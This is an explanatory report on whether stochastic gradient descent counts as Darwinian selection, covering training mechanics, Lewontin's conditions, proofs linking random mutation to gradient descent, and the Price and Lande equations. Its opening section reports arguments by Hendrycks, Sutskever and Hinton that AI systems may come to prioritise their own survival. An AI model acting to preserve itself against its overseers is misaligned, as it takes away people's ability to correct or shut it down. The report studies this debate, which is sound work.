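# Whether stochastic gradient descent is a form of Darwinian selection

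## What gradient descent and natural selection each do

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks, including large language models. The network starts out performing badly. Each step measures its errors on a handful of examples and slightly changes every adjustable number in the network in the direction that reduces them. Natural selection is the process by which organisms that leave more offspring pass their inherited traits to a growing share of a population. Both processes turn something that works poorly into something that works well, through many small steps and without a plan of the finished product. People in AI research often say that training "selects" networks as evolution selects organisms. Some intend a loose comparison, while others mean that training really is a form of Darwinian selection and should have the same effects.

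The difference matters because natural selection tends to produce creatures that guard their own survival and compete for resources, and often for dominance. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* opens with a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will favour "systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". The paper responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among developers will subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had drawn the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never passed through natural selection.

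Hendrycks on one side and Zador and LeCun on the other at least agree that an evolutionary history would be a reason to worry. If training is Darwinian selection, every trained network already has such a history. (Some fears do not depend on this at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the author of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Nothing in that argument mentions evolution.)

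### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has about 405 billion of them, arranged in 126 layers. Numbers that encode the input enter the first layer, each layer transforms them and passes them on, and the last layer gives the output. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers and usually set the parameters to random values, which training then adjusts.

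Training requires a score, usually the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its task. As Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains, the task in pretraining, the first phase of training for a language model, is to predict what comes next in a document, such as a news article or a piece of code. The loss is then normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

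The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope says how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and the others stayed put. Taken together they give the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, so training moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ' = θ − α∇L

Here θ is the whole list of parameters before the step, and θ' is the list after it. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

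A model with one parameter, x, can illustrate gradient descent. If the loss is L = x²/2, the slope at any point is x. At x = 1, the loss is 0.5 and the slope is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves x to 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.405. The slope is now 0.9, so the next step is a little shorter and moves x to 0.81. After ten steps, x is about 0.35 and the loss is about 0.06. A learning rate of 1 would have reached the minimum in one step, but only because this loss is so simple. A rate of 2 would have moved x to −1, where the loss is 0.5 again, and with any higher rate the loss would grow at every step.

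Stochastic gradient descent is called stochastic because it computes the gradient for each step on a small random batch of training examples. Using every example would take far too much computation. Suppose the loss is an average over two examples, with (x − 1)²/2 for one and (x + 1)²/2 for the other. The average is x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope at x = 1 is 1, but the slope there is 0 on the first example alone and 2 on the second. With a step size of 0.1, a batch of one example either leaves x at 1 or moves it to 0.8. The average of these results is 0.9, which is where a step using both examples would move x. The difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data is called the gradient noise.

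Backpropagation computes the slopes, even for billions of parameters, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. With an input of 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The slope for w₂ is the error times the number that reached w₂, or 1 × 2 = 2. To get the slope for w₁, the algorithm carries the error back through w₂, multiplying it by 3, and then multiplies by the input, giving 3. Raising w₁ from 2 to 2.01 increases the loss by about 0.03, which matches this slope.

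In a real network, the same calculation runs through every layer, and one backward pass gives the slopes of all the parameters at once. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress how much information this is. For every batch, the calculation shows, for each of the billions or trillions of parameters, how much better or worse the whole system's predictions would have been if that parameter had been slightly different. The step then overwrites the old parameters with new ones.

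### How natural selection changes a population

For natural selection the usual starting point is the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
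2. Differing fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

While these three hold, the population will evolve. Fitness in biology means the expected number of surviving offspring. (Computer scientists who write evolutionary algorithms borrowed the word for a score that the designer assigns, which has caused some confusion.)

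The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. They do not require scarcity either. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, as long as one strain divides faster. The conditions are also not limited to organisms. Anything in nature that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve, from molecules to communities of species, so it is reasonable to ask whether software does too.

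His example with molecules shows all three conditions in a test tube. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made copies and occasionally made a mistake, which supplied the variation. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits copying. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes, a large difference in fitness. Copies of the mutant were resistant too, which is heredity. If one molecule in a thousand is the mutant and growth continues at these rates, then after 41 minutes the original type has doubled ten times and the mutant about twenty times, and the mutant is in the majority. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant would have had no advantage.

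The copying mistakes in that tube are mutations, random changes in what offspring inherit. The chance that a mutation arises doesn't depend on whether it helps. Mutations are rare in living cells. Boudry and Friederich give a raw error rate of about one in 100,000 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and cite a review for a rate of one in ten billion or lower per generation in complex cells, after proofreading and repair.

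Populations also change by chance. A population of ten might have five individuals with one variant of a gene and five with another, where neither variant has any advantage. If each of ten offspring takes its variant from a parent drawn at random, the next generation has an even split only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time one variant becomes more common, and over enough generations one of them will vanish. Biologists call this genetic drift. It is weaker in larger populations. The typical shift in one generation is 16 percentage points among ten individuals and half a point among ten thousand.

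Natural selection and gradient descent are both commonly pictured as movement on a landscape. In a fitness landscape, each possible genetic make-up is a location, and its fitness is the height there. Mutation places offspring a short way from their parents, selection favours those that land higher, and drift moves the population at random. Upside down, this landscape looks a lot like the loss of a neural network, with parameters in place of genes and a point moving downhill in place of a population climbing. Much of the intuition that the two processes are alike comes from this picture, although a population occupies many points at once and an ordinary training run occupies only one.

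### Three meanings of "selection"

People use "selection" for quite different processes, and much of the dispute about training depends on which one a speaker means.

In the broad sense, selection is any process that keeps changes that score better and discards those that score worse. It doesn't require a population or offspring. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in roughly this way. It swims in a straight line for longer when the surroundings are good, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. Replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a LessWrong user proposed this behavior as the better biological counterpart of gradient descent.

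Darwinian selection in the strict sense is change in a population because individuals with different inherited traits reproduce at different rates. Lewontin's conditions describe this process. Whether anything in a training run meets them is less obvious than either side tends to assume.

Breeding is selection in which people choose which individuals reproduce, using their own criteria. It also meets Lewontin's conditions, which can be met whoever or whatever causes the differences in reproduction. Darwin used breeders' "methodical selection" to prepare readers of *On the Origin of Species* for natural selection, with "unconscious selection", in which people simply favour certain animals, as a step between. Boudry and Friederich consider it a merely verbal matter whether breeding counts as natural selection. They object to changing the definition halfway through an argument, because breeding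 and blind selection can produce opposite traits. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, but they have also produced fighting dogs when they wanted them.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of this change of definition. They argue that he shows AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, maintains that AI development today looks much more like the domestication of animals. That claim is about which systems companies build, copy and release, whereas the claim about gradient descent is about how one network's parameters change during training. A company could literally breed its models whatever algorithm it used to train them.

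### The comparison in use

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman uses the boldest wording in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He starts from the ways training a network differs from human learning. Networks, unlike people, have separate phases of training and use. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person sees. A person can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but training a network further requires a large dataset. A network that trains on a new skill can also abruptly lose an old one, which rarely happens to people.

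His explanation is that researchers were wrong to compare gradient descent with human learning. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, and human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed. Gradient descent would then be expected to need a lot of data, because evolution also needed an enormous amount of experience, over billions of years, to produce a brain that learns quickly.

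Buckman's title equates gradient descent with evolution, but in the essay he calls them "analogous" and expects that a better framing will eventually replace his. He acknowledges as a weakness that large language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters (about three billion), so training may pack in more than evolution did. But in a footnote he makes a stronger claim: under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to compute the same update. This mathematical claim needs a proof, and proofs of this kind exist for small mutations.

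Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, wrote in a post reproduced by MarketNews that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He reasoned that a network with billions of parameters needs a rich source of information to avoid starting from scratch, and that although nobody is going to re-run evolution, the internet has a vast supply of documents. Yet in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Willison excerpted on his weblog, Karpathy said that "we're not doing training by evolution" and described the method as imitation of humans. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about the purpose of pretraining and the second is about its method.

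Yudkowsky and Soares also say that gradient descent has much in common with natural selection, since both blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. But the same page is about the differences, above all that natural selection has to work through a small genome that must produce an entire brain. In this report's terms, the resemblance they assert is selection in the broad sense.

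People who compare gradient descent with natural selection disagree about which biological process corresponds to gradient descent. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes both as outer algorithms that edit an inner one. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and the outer one, which probably includes gradient descent, improves the player. In the history of the brain, the inner algorithm is whatever the brain runs, and the outer one is natural selection. CuriousApe11 asked whether this puts gradient descent at the wrong level. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which its connections change with experience. In AI, engineers choose the architecture and the starting state, and gradient descent is the rule they pick for changing the connections. Its counterpart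 would then be learning within one lifetime, which is the comparison Buckman wants to give up. Steven Byrnes replied that he largely agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but he thought it could still illustrate some general points, such as that a system trained on a reward need not end up with the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. He added that anyone who thinks evolution brings in too many unwanted associations can make the same point with other examples.

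## Why small random mutations add up to gradient descent

Buckman claims in the footnote that evolution changes traits, on average, in the direction of the gradient of fitness. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a similar result for a very simple evolutionary algorithm in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021). The algorithm changes all the parameters of a neural network at random, then keeps or discards the change depending on how the loss changed. If the changes are small enough, the network drifts down the gradient, although the algorithm never calculates it. The researchers call this procedure neuroevolution, but the word usually covers a much wider family of methods, including some that evolve whole populations of networks or rewire the connections between neurons. They say these more complicated methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

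The mathematics comes from physics. In the 1990s, Kikuchi and coworkers studied a standard method of simulating particles, which proposes random moves and accepts some of them. They showed that if the moves are small enough, the simulated particle behaves like a real one pulled by a force and jostled by random collisions. Whitelam and colleagues treat a whole neural network as a single particle, whose position is the list of all the network's parameters and whose energy is the loss.

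### The algorithm

The paper writes x for the list of parameters and U for the loss. Each round of training has two steps:

1. Mutation: add a random number to every parameter at once. Each number comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mutation scale.
2. Acceptance: work out how much the loss has changed, ΔU. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, exp(−βΔU)), and otherwise go back to the old one.

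If a mutation lowers the loss, ΔU is negative and the exponential is greater than 1, so the algorithm always keeps the mutation. If the mutation raises the loss, the algorithm may still keep it, but is less likely to the more the loss rises. The number β sets how strict the test is, from keeping every mutation at β = 0 to rejecting every one that raises the loss at β = ∞.

The one-parameter loss U = x²/2 shows why this moves the network downhill. Suppose x = 1 and β = 2. A mutation of −0.05 lowers the loss, so the algorithm keeps it. A mutation of +0.05 raises the loss by 0.05125, so the algorithm keeps it with probability exp(−0.1025), or about 0.903. The two mutations are equally likely, so the average change in x is (0.903 × 0.05 − 0.05)/2, or about −0.0024, which is slightly downhill.

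### The average step

The same pairing works for any number of parameters. When the random changes are small and ε is the list of them, the loss changes by approximately ε·∇U, which is the sum of each parameter's change times its slope. The chance of keeping a harmful mutation is then about 1 − β(ε·∇U).

Every mutation ε has a mirror image, −ε, which is just as likely. One of the two lowers the loss and always survives. The other survives slightly less often. On average the pair moves the network by

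−(β/2) ε (ε·∇U)

What remains is to average this over all possible mutations. The expression for any one parameter includes its own random change multiplied by the random change of every other parameter. Those changes are independent, so the products average to zero. The exception is the parameter's change multiplied by itself, which averages σ². This leaves

mean step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U

which is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

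This works even though the algorithm changes thousands of parameters together and gets back a single number, the new loss. Each parameter's change affects the loss in proportion to its own slope, while the other changes are as likely to help as to hurt. Over many rounds, a parameter with a steep slope therefore moves the right way more reliably than one with a gentle slope. In the one-parameter example with σ = 0.05, the formula gives a mean step of 2 × 0.0025/2 × 1 = 0.0025, close to what the single pair of mutations gave.

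### From single steps to a whole run

To describe a whole training run, Whitelam and colleagues follow P(x, t), the probability that the network has parameters x after t rounds. It changes according to what physicists call a master equation:

∂P(x, t)/∂t = ∫ [P(x − ε, t) W(x − ε, ε) − P(x, t) W(x, ε)] dε

Here W(x, ε) is the probability density for a network at x to receive the mutation ε and keep it. The first term accounts for networks arriving at x, and the second for those leaving. The equation holds for mutations of any size, and its only approximation is treating rounds as continuous time.

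The approximation comes next. If σ is small, the values at x − ε are nearly the same as those at x, so the paper expands them around x and drops everything beyond second order in ε. After this, only two facts about the mutations matter: the average accepted change in each parameter, Aᵢ, and the average product of the accepted changes in two parameters, Bᵢⱼ. The master equation becomes

∂P/∂t = −Σᵢ ∂ᵢ(AᵢP) + ½ Σᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(BᵢⱼP)

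The network's possible positions form a cloud, which the first term moves and the second spreads out. A is the mean step already calculated. B is σ² when i and j are the same parameter and zero otherwise, because at finite β the algorithm keeps nearly all sufficiently small mutations.

An equivalent equation, called a Langevin equation, describes the path of a single network:

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + ξ(t)

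The last term is Gaussian white noise, which gives every parameter a fresh random push with variance σ² in each round. In the example, the mean step is 0.0025 and a typical push is 0.05, twenty times as large. Over a few rounds, x would therefore seem to wander, with no obvious tendency to fall.

### Rejecting every harmful mutation

The calculation above assumed that β(ε·∇U) is small, which can't be true when β is infinite. The infinite case is worth covering because it is the simplest form of trial and error, where you make a random change and undo it if the loss goes up.

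The quickest derivation is in a later paper. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, splits each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For small mutations, only the part along the gradient affects the loss. It points uphill half the time, and then the algorithm throws the whole mutation away. Averaging the surviving downhill half of a bell curve with zeros for the rejected half gives a mean downhill movement of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The part at right angles averages to zero, since the algorithm has no reason to prefer one side to the other. The equation is now

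dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇U/|∇U| + η(t)

where the noise η has variance σ²/2 for each parameter, half as much as before, because half of the mutations never happen.

Dividing the gradient by its own length, |∇U|, leaves an arrow of length 1, so the network drifts in the direction of steepest descent at the same speed on steep and gentle slopes. Researchers call this normalised gradient descent, and the 2021 paper also uses the word "clipped". The speed doesn't depend on the slope because the test for each mutation uses only whether the loss rose, not how much. In the example with σ = 0.05, the mean step is about 0.02 at both x = 1 and x = 0.5, whereas the step of ordinary gradient descent would halve.

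Whitelam also lets the parent produce M mutant offspring, the best of which replaces it unless all of them are worse. The drift still follows the normalised gradient, but the mean step is longer and grows like √(2 ln M) for large M. With 100 offspring, it is about six times as long as with one.

### Smaller mutations do not always mean less noise

At finite β, shrinking σ does not remove the noise, so the path of a single network does not settle onto the path of gradient descent.

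If the slope stays at 1, with β = 2 and σ = 0.05, the mean step is 0.0025, so drifting a distance of 1 takes 400 rounds. Random pushes partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 400 rounds they add up to about 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the mutations are ten times smaller, the mean step is a hundred times smaller, because it depends on σ², and covering the same distance takes 40,000 rounds. Each push is then only 0.005, but there are a hundred times as many, so they again add up to about 0.005 × 200 = 1. Smaller mutations therefore slow training without reducing the total noise over a given distance.

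The difference from gradient descent is clearer in the long run. Whitelam and colleagues show that at finite β the network eventually wanders among all possible parameter values, visiting each with a probability proportional to exp(−βU). For U = x²/2 and β = 2, this is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/β = 0.5. Gradient descent on the same loss goes to zero and stays there. The mutating network is typically about 0.7 away from zero and its average loss is 0.25, and neither number depends on σ.

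The noise also slows the fall in the average loss. According to Whitelam and colleagues, the average loss at finite β falls by (βσ²/2)|∇U|² per round, which is 0.0025 at x = 1. But the random pushes raise the average loss wherever the loss curves upwards. In this example they raise it by σ²/2, or 0.00125, so the real rate is half of what the formula gives. Both amounts shrink in proportion to σ², so taking the limit of small mutations doesn't remove the discrepancy. A stricter test makes the discrepancy negligible, since at β = 1,000 the omitted amount would be only a thousandth of the formula's value at x = 1.

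When the algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, smaller mutations make the path less noisy, because the mean step shrinks only in proportion to σ. At σ = 0.05, drifting a distance of 1 takes about 50 rounds, and the formula above gives a noise of about 0.25. At σ = 0.0005, it takes about 5,000 rounds, with a noise of about 0.025. A single run with small enough mutations therefore follows the path of normalised gradient descent, whereas at finite β only an average over many runs can follow gradient descent.

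### The simulations

The proof is exact only for infinitely small mutations, so Whitelam and colleagues tested whether the match holds for mutations of a usable size. They first trained a network of 90 parameters in a single hidden layer to reproduce one wave of a sine function. They used normalised gradient descent and, separately, mutation with every harmful change rejected, starting from the same initial parameters each time. The mutation scale was about 0.0000025, so a full run took about ten million mutations.

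Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs lay close to that path, both for single parameters and for the loss, though it differed somewhat for the largest parameters. With larger mutations the runs scattered more widely, so the same number of runs gave a less precise average. When mutations are large enough, the approximation itself fails, and averaging more runs would not help.

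The second network had 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers and learned another sine function. The network's architecture does not appear in the proof, and the match with gradient descent was again close. When the researchers averaged each parameter over 100 runs, they got essentially the same network as gradient descent. An earlier version of the paper, by Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), includes the same test with mutations a thousand times larger, and those results no longer matched gradient descent.

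They tested finite β on a network with one layer of 256 hidden neurons, setting β to 1,000. Individual runs looked almost nothing like gradient descent, as expected from the argument about noise. The average of 1,000 runs followed it, though less closely than in the other tests, and the gap narrowed as more runs were averaged. The loss initially fell at a different rate from that of gradient descent, and making the mutations a tenth of the size reduced that difference.

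These networks are tiny, and a sine function is easy to learn. *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2022) tests the strict version of the algorithm on a more familiar task, recognising handwritten digits, with a network of 13,002 parameters. After 100,000 passes through the training images, the best mutation scale gave about 95% accuracy on new images, and the best learning rate for gradient descent gave about 96%. Gradient descent improved faster at first and tolerated a wider range of step sizes.

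Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than a similar path, since two quite different methods could both reach 95%. The researchers say that the learning dynamics differ from those of standard gradient descent because the strict algorithm approximates normalised gradient descent. The share of mutations accepted also indicates whether they are still small enough for the theory to apply. In the limit the theory describes, the strict algorithm accepts half of all mutations, since half of them reduce the loss. On a sine task in the same paper, that share became very small once the loss was low. The algorithm was still learning at that point, but it no longer met the conditions of the proof.

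The 2021 paper predicts this, and describes how the process changes as the mutation size σ grows. Vanishingly small mutations give noisy gradient descent, and slightly larger ones approximate it. Still larger mutations give a different process that can also learn, but with very large ones the network does not learn in any reasonable time.

### What "small enough" requires

The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the mutations must be. Whitelam gives the condition |∇U| ≫ σ‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the greatest curvature in any direction. This means the slope must not change much over the length of one mutation. In the example U = x²/2, the curvature is 1 and the slope is x, so with σ = 0.05 the condition holds at x = 1 and fails near x = 0.05. It always fails where the slope is zero, including at a minimum.

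He demonstrated the failure on a network of 241 parameters, giving each parent five offspring and averaging 480 runs. The average loss followed normalised gradient descent until the slope had fallen to about σ times the curvature, then diverged from it. He repeated this with mutations ten times smaller, for which, by his condition, the match should last until the slope is ten times gentler.

The effect of curvature also adds up over the parameters. The strict algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, and its expected progress per round is about σ|∇U|/√(2π), minus a quarter of σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With one parameter, a slope of 1, a curvature of 1 and σ = 0.05, the first term is about 0.02 and the curvature term is only about 0.0006. With a thousand parameters that each have a curvature of 1, and the same overall slope and σ, the curvature term is about 0.6.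 The formula then predicts that the loss will rise, which the strict algorithm never allows, so the mutations must be too large for the formula to apply. It applies only when σ is well below 0.0016.

Whitelam and colleagues found a similar practical problem in networks with very uneven structure. Mutations of a fixed size may overwhelm the neurons in one part of the network while barely affecting those in another, and training then fails. They avoided this by letting the mutation scale differ between parameters and by favouring moves that resemble those already accepted.

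### Averaging the runs

Averaging the Langevin equation over many runs removes the noise and leaves the average of the gradients at each run's position. Gradient descent uses a different quantity, the gradient at a single position. Whitelam and colleagues write the averaged equation as if the two were the same, which leaves a gap in the step from one run to the average of many.

The average slope across runs equals the slope at their average position if the loss is quadratic, because the slope then changes at a constant rate. For U = x²/2, two runs at x = 0 and x = 2 have slopes of 0 and 2. Their average slope is 1, which is also the slope at their average position, x = 1. For U = x⁴/4, the slope is x³, so the same two runs have slopes of 0 and 8. Their average slope is 4, but the slope at x = 1 is still 1.

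They are nearly the same for any smooth loss if the runs stay close together, because every smooth curve looks quadratic over a short enough distance. With tiny mutations, the strict algorithm's runs stay close together for some time, which is why the tests on sine functions came out so well. At finite β, the runs spread out however small the mutations are, and how closely their average matches gradient descent depends on the shape of the loss.

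The match between gradient descent and the average of many mutating runs can fail completely when the loss has two valleys. For example, U = (x² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1 and a hill between them at 0. Gradient descent from x = 0.1 goes to 1. Mutating runs from the same point will end up in both valleys, perhaps in nearly equal numbers, and their average position will then be near the top of the hill, a bad solution even though every run found a good one. Neural networks have many separate valleys. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, gives a different list of parameters for a network that behaves identically.

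This limits the 2021 paper's strong claim that when the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore perform equally well on new data. For the strict algorithm with very small mutations, each run does end up close to the network that gradient descent finds. But at finite β, the matching network is an average that may not have appeared in any run.

### One network and an exact loss

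Whitelam and colleagues stress that "a population of individuals is not required". Their algorithm mutates a single network and accepts or rejects each mutation. The thousand simulation runs are not a population either, because they never compete, none leaves more copies than another, and each counts equally in the average. The algorithm is therefore selection in the broad sense, but hardly in the strict sense.

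The proof also assumes that the same parameters always give the same loss, but in SGD the loss also depends on which training examples are in the batch. A common objection is that the proof has the wrong kind of noise, because its randomness comes from the mutations and not from the choice of examples. As it stands, the result connects mutation with gradient descent on all the data.

One way to try to close this gap is to test each mutation on a random batch. At finite β this gives the right average step, because the mean step is proportional to the batch's gradient, and the batch gradients average to the full gradient. The strict algorithm can fail badly here because it ignores the size of a slope. The two training examples used earlier have losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2. At x = 0.5, their slopes are −0.5 and 1.5, so the slope of the average loss is 0.5 and gradient descent moves x towards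 zero. If the strict algorithm tests each mutation on one example chosen at random, it pushes x up with the first example as hard as it pushes x down with the second, so on average x doesn't move. The same is true anywhere between −1 and 1.

### A proof that starts from reproduction

A second argument leads to a similar conclusion from a model that looks more like biology. A single-celled organism divides into a perfect copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the parent of the next generation. The mutant's chance of becoming the parent depends on how much its fitness score exceeds the copy's, and a higher score never reduces this chance. If the copy becomes the parent, the process repeats until a mutant does.

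Suppose the genome is two numbers that give a position on a map, and fitness rises by 1 for each unit north. Each mutation moves the offspring 0.1 north, south, east or west with equal probability. The mutant's chance of winning might be 52.5% if it lies to the north, 47.5% if it lies to the south, and 50% if it lies to the east or west, where its fitness is the same as its parent's. The next successful mutant then lies to the north 26.25% of the time and to the south 23.75% of the time. Steps east and west each occur 25% of the time, so they cancel out on average. The average step is 0.0025 north, which is the direction of the gradient.

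The general proof replaces the four directions with all possible ones. For a very small mutation, the gain in fitness depends only on the mutation's length, the steepness of the gradient, and the angle between the mutation and the gradient. Mutations are equally common in all directions, and selection favours those at a small angle to the gradient. Every mutation to one side of the gradient has an equally successful counterpart on the other side, so the sideways movements cancel and the remaining movement is along the gradient.

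This covers a wide range of selection rules, including both of the acceptance rules in the 2021 paper. It establishes less about each of them, since it gives the direction of the average step but not its length, which depends on how the chance of winning varies with the advantage. (Fitness here is a score, as in evolutionary algorithms, and not the biologist's expected number of offspring.)

The argument needs six simplifying assumptions, and natural selection in the wild doesn't fully satisfy any of them:

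1. Fitness is a fixed function of the genome. In nature it changes with the environment and with the competitors, so evolution may resemble gradient descent for a while and yet have no fixed landscape to climb.
2. The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities. DNA is a string of letters that can change in length, so strictly speaking fitness has no gradient, only differences between one genome and the next.
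3. Mutations are equally likely in all directions. If some kinds are more common than others, the average step leans towards those kinds, and the result is a biased version of gradient descent.
4. Mutations are infinitely small. With real ones, selection responds to the difference in fitness across the whole length of the mutation, which only approximates the slope. The size of a step also depends on the strength of selection, whereas an engineer can set the learning rate of SGD separately.
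5. The population never exceeds two.
6. Each offspring inherits from a single parent, with no mixing of genes.

The limit on population size is the easiest to relax. If mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears, the same proof works, with the chance of spreading to the whole population in place of the chance of beating one copy. But real populations carry many mutations at the same time, and the proof doesn't cover what happens when these compete. If two beneficial mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, those members' descendants compete, and one of the mutations may be lost.

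Sex can make small random mutations add up to gradient descent, because it can combine mutations from different individuals in one descendant. If genes eventually mix through the whole population, and the mutations are too small to alter one another's advantages, then each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. The total change in the genome is the sum of the mutations that spread. Each of these points along the gradient on average, so their sum does too. This also requires that the fitness function stay fixed and that the population never split into separate species.

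This last version has a real population that meets Lewontin's conditions, so it is Darwinian selection in the strict sense. The algorithm in the 2021 paper has only a single network, but its average step points in the same direction. Since Darwinian and non-Darwinian processes can both obey the same equation for the average step, that equation can't show whether a process is Darwinian. The proofs also show only that random mutation and selection lead to something like gradient descent, not the reverse. An engineer who computes the gradient directly gets the same drift without producing or rejecting any mutants.

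The assumption that mutations are equally likely in all directions matters even in the simplest algorithm. Whitelam and colleagues consider giving each parameter its own mutation scale, σᵢ. At finite β, the mean step for that parameter is then −(βσᵢ²/2) times its slope. A parameter whose mutations are twice as large as another's therefore moves four times as fast on the same slope, and the network no longer takes the steepest way down.

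## How a population's variation acts as a learning rate

Just as parameters with larger mutations move faster, a trait evolves faster in a population whose members differ widely in it. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 from which this follows. It gives the exact change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is an individual's value for the trait and θ̄ is the population's average. The relative fitness w is the individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance Cov(w, θ) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δθ is the difference in the trait between offspring and their parent, and E averages wΔθ over all the parents.

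Suppose a quarter of a population has θ = 1, half has θ = 2 and a quarter has θ = 3, with relative fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The average θ is 2. If offspring are identical to their parents, the next generation has shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the average is 2.1. The covariance accounts for all of this 0.1 increase. The shares of the three types changed, but no individual's trait did. If the third type's offspring average 2.9 instead of 3, the second term is 0.25 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.03, and the average rises only to 2.07.

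### From covariance to slope

In this example, fitness rises by 0.2 for each unit of the trait. The variance of the trait, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.1, the same as the covariance. This is no coincidence, because the slope of the best-fitting line through any set of points is the covariance divided by the variance. The part of the change due to selection is therefore always

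Cov(w, θ) = variance × slope

Now suppose that only 5% of the population has θ = 1, 5% has θ = 3 and everyone else has θ = 2, with the same fitnesses as before. The slope is still 0.2, but the variance is 0.1, so the average rises by only 0.02. The variance multiplies the slope to give the step, as the learning rate does in gradient descent. In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) calls variance the "fuel" for selection. If everyone is the same, selection can't change anything, however steep the slope.

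In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank writes the same product as Mf for any number of traits. The list f contains the slope for each trait with the other traits held fixed. M is the covariance matrix, a table with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere.

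### Lande's equation

The slope of a line fitted to a whole population is not quite a gradient, which is a slope at one point. For traits that follow a bell curve, the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande found an exact version with a true gradient in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The gradient measures how ln W̄ changes as each average increases slightly. G is the covariance matrix again, but it includes only variation that offspring inherit. The equation uses the logarithm because only relative fitness matters. If every individual left twice as many offspring, each type's share of the population would stay the same, and so would the slope of ln W̄.

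With one fully inherited trait, the equation follows from the shape of the bell curve. Shifting the curve up by a tiny amount d changes the number of individuals at z by a proportion d(z − z̄)/G, which is positive above the average and negative below it. Mean fitness therefore changes by d × Cov(W, z)/G, where W is fitness before dividing by the average. The slope of ln W̄ is then Cov(w, z)/G, and multiplying by G gives the covariance in the Price equation.

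Because the gradient is that of mean fitness, the population's spread smooths the fitness landscape it responds to, so a bump much narrower than the population has little effect. Grimmer notes that many evolution strategies use the same smoothing. They score random variants of one list of parameters, then move the list by the variants' score-weighted average.

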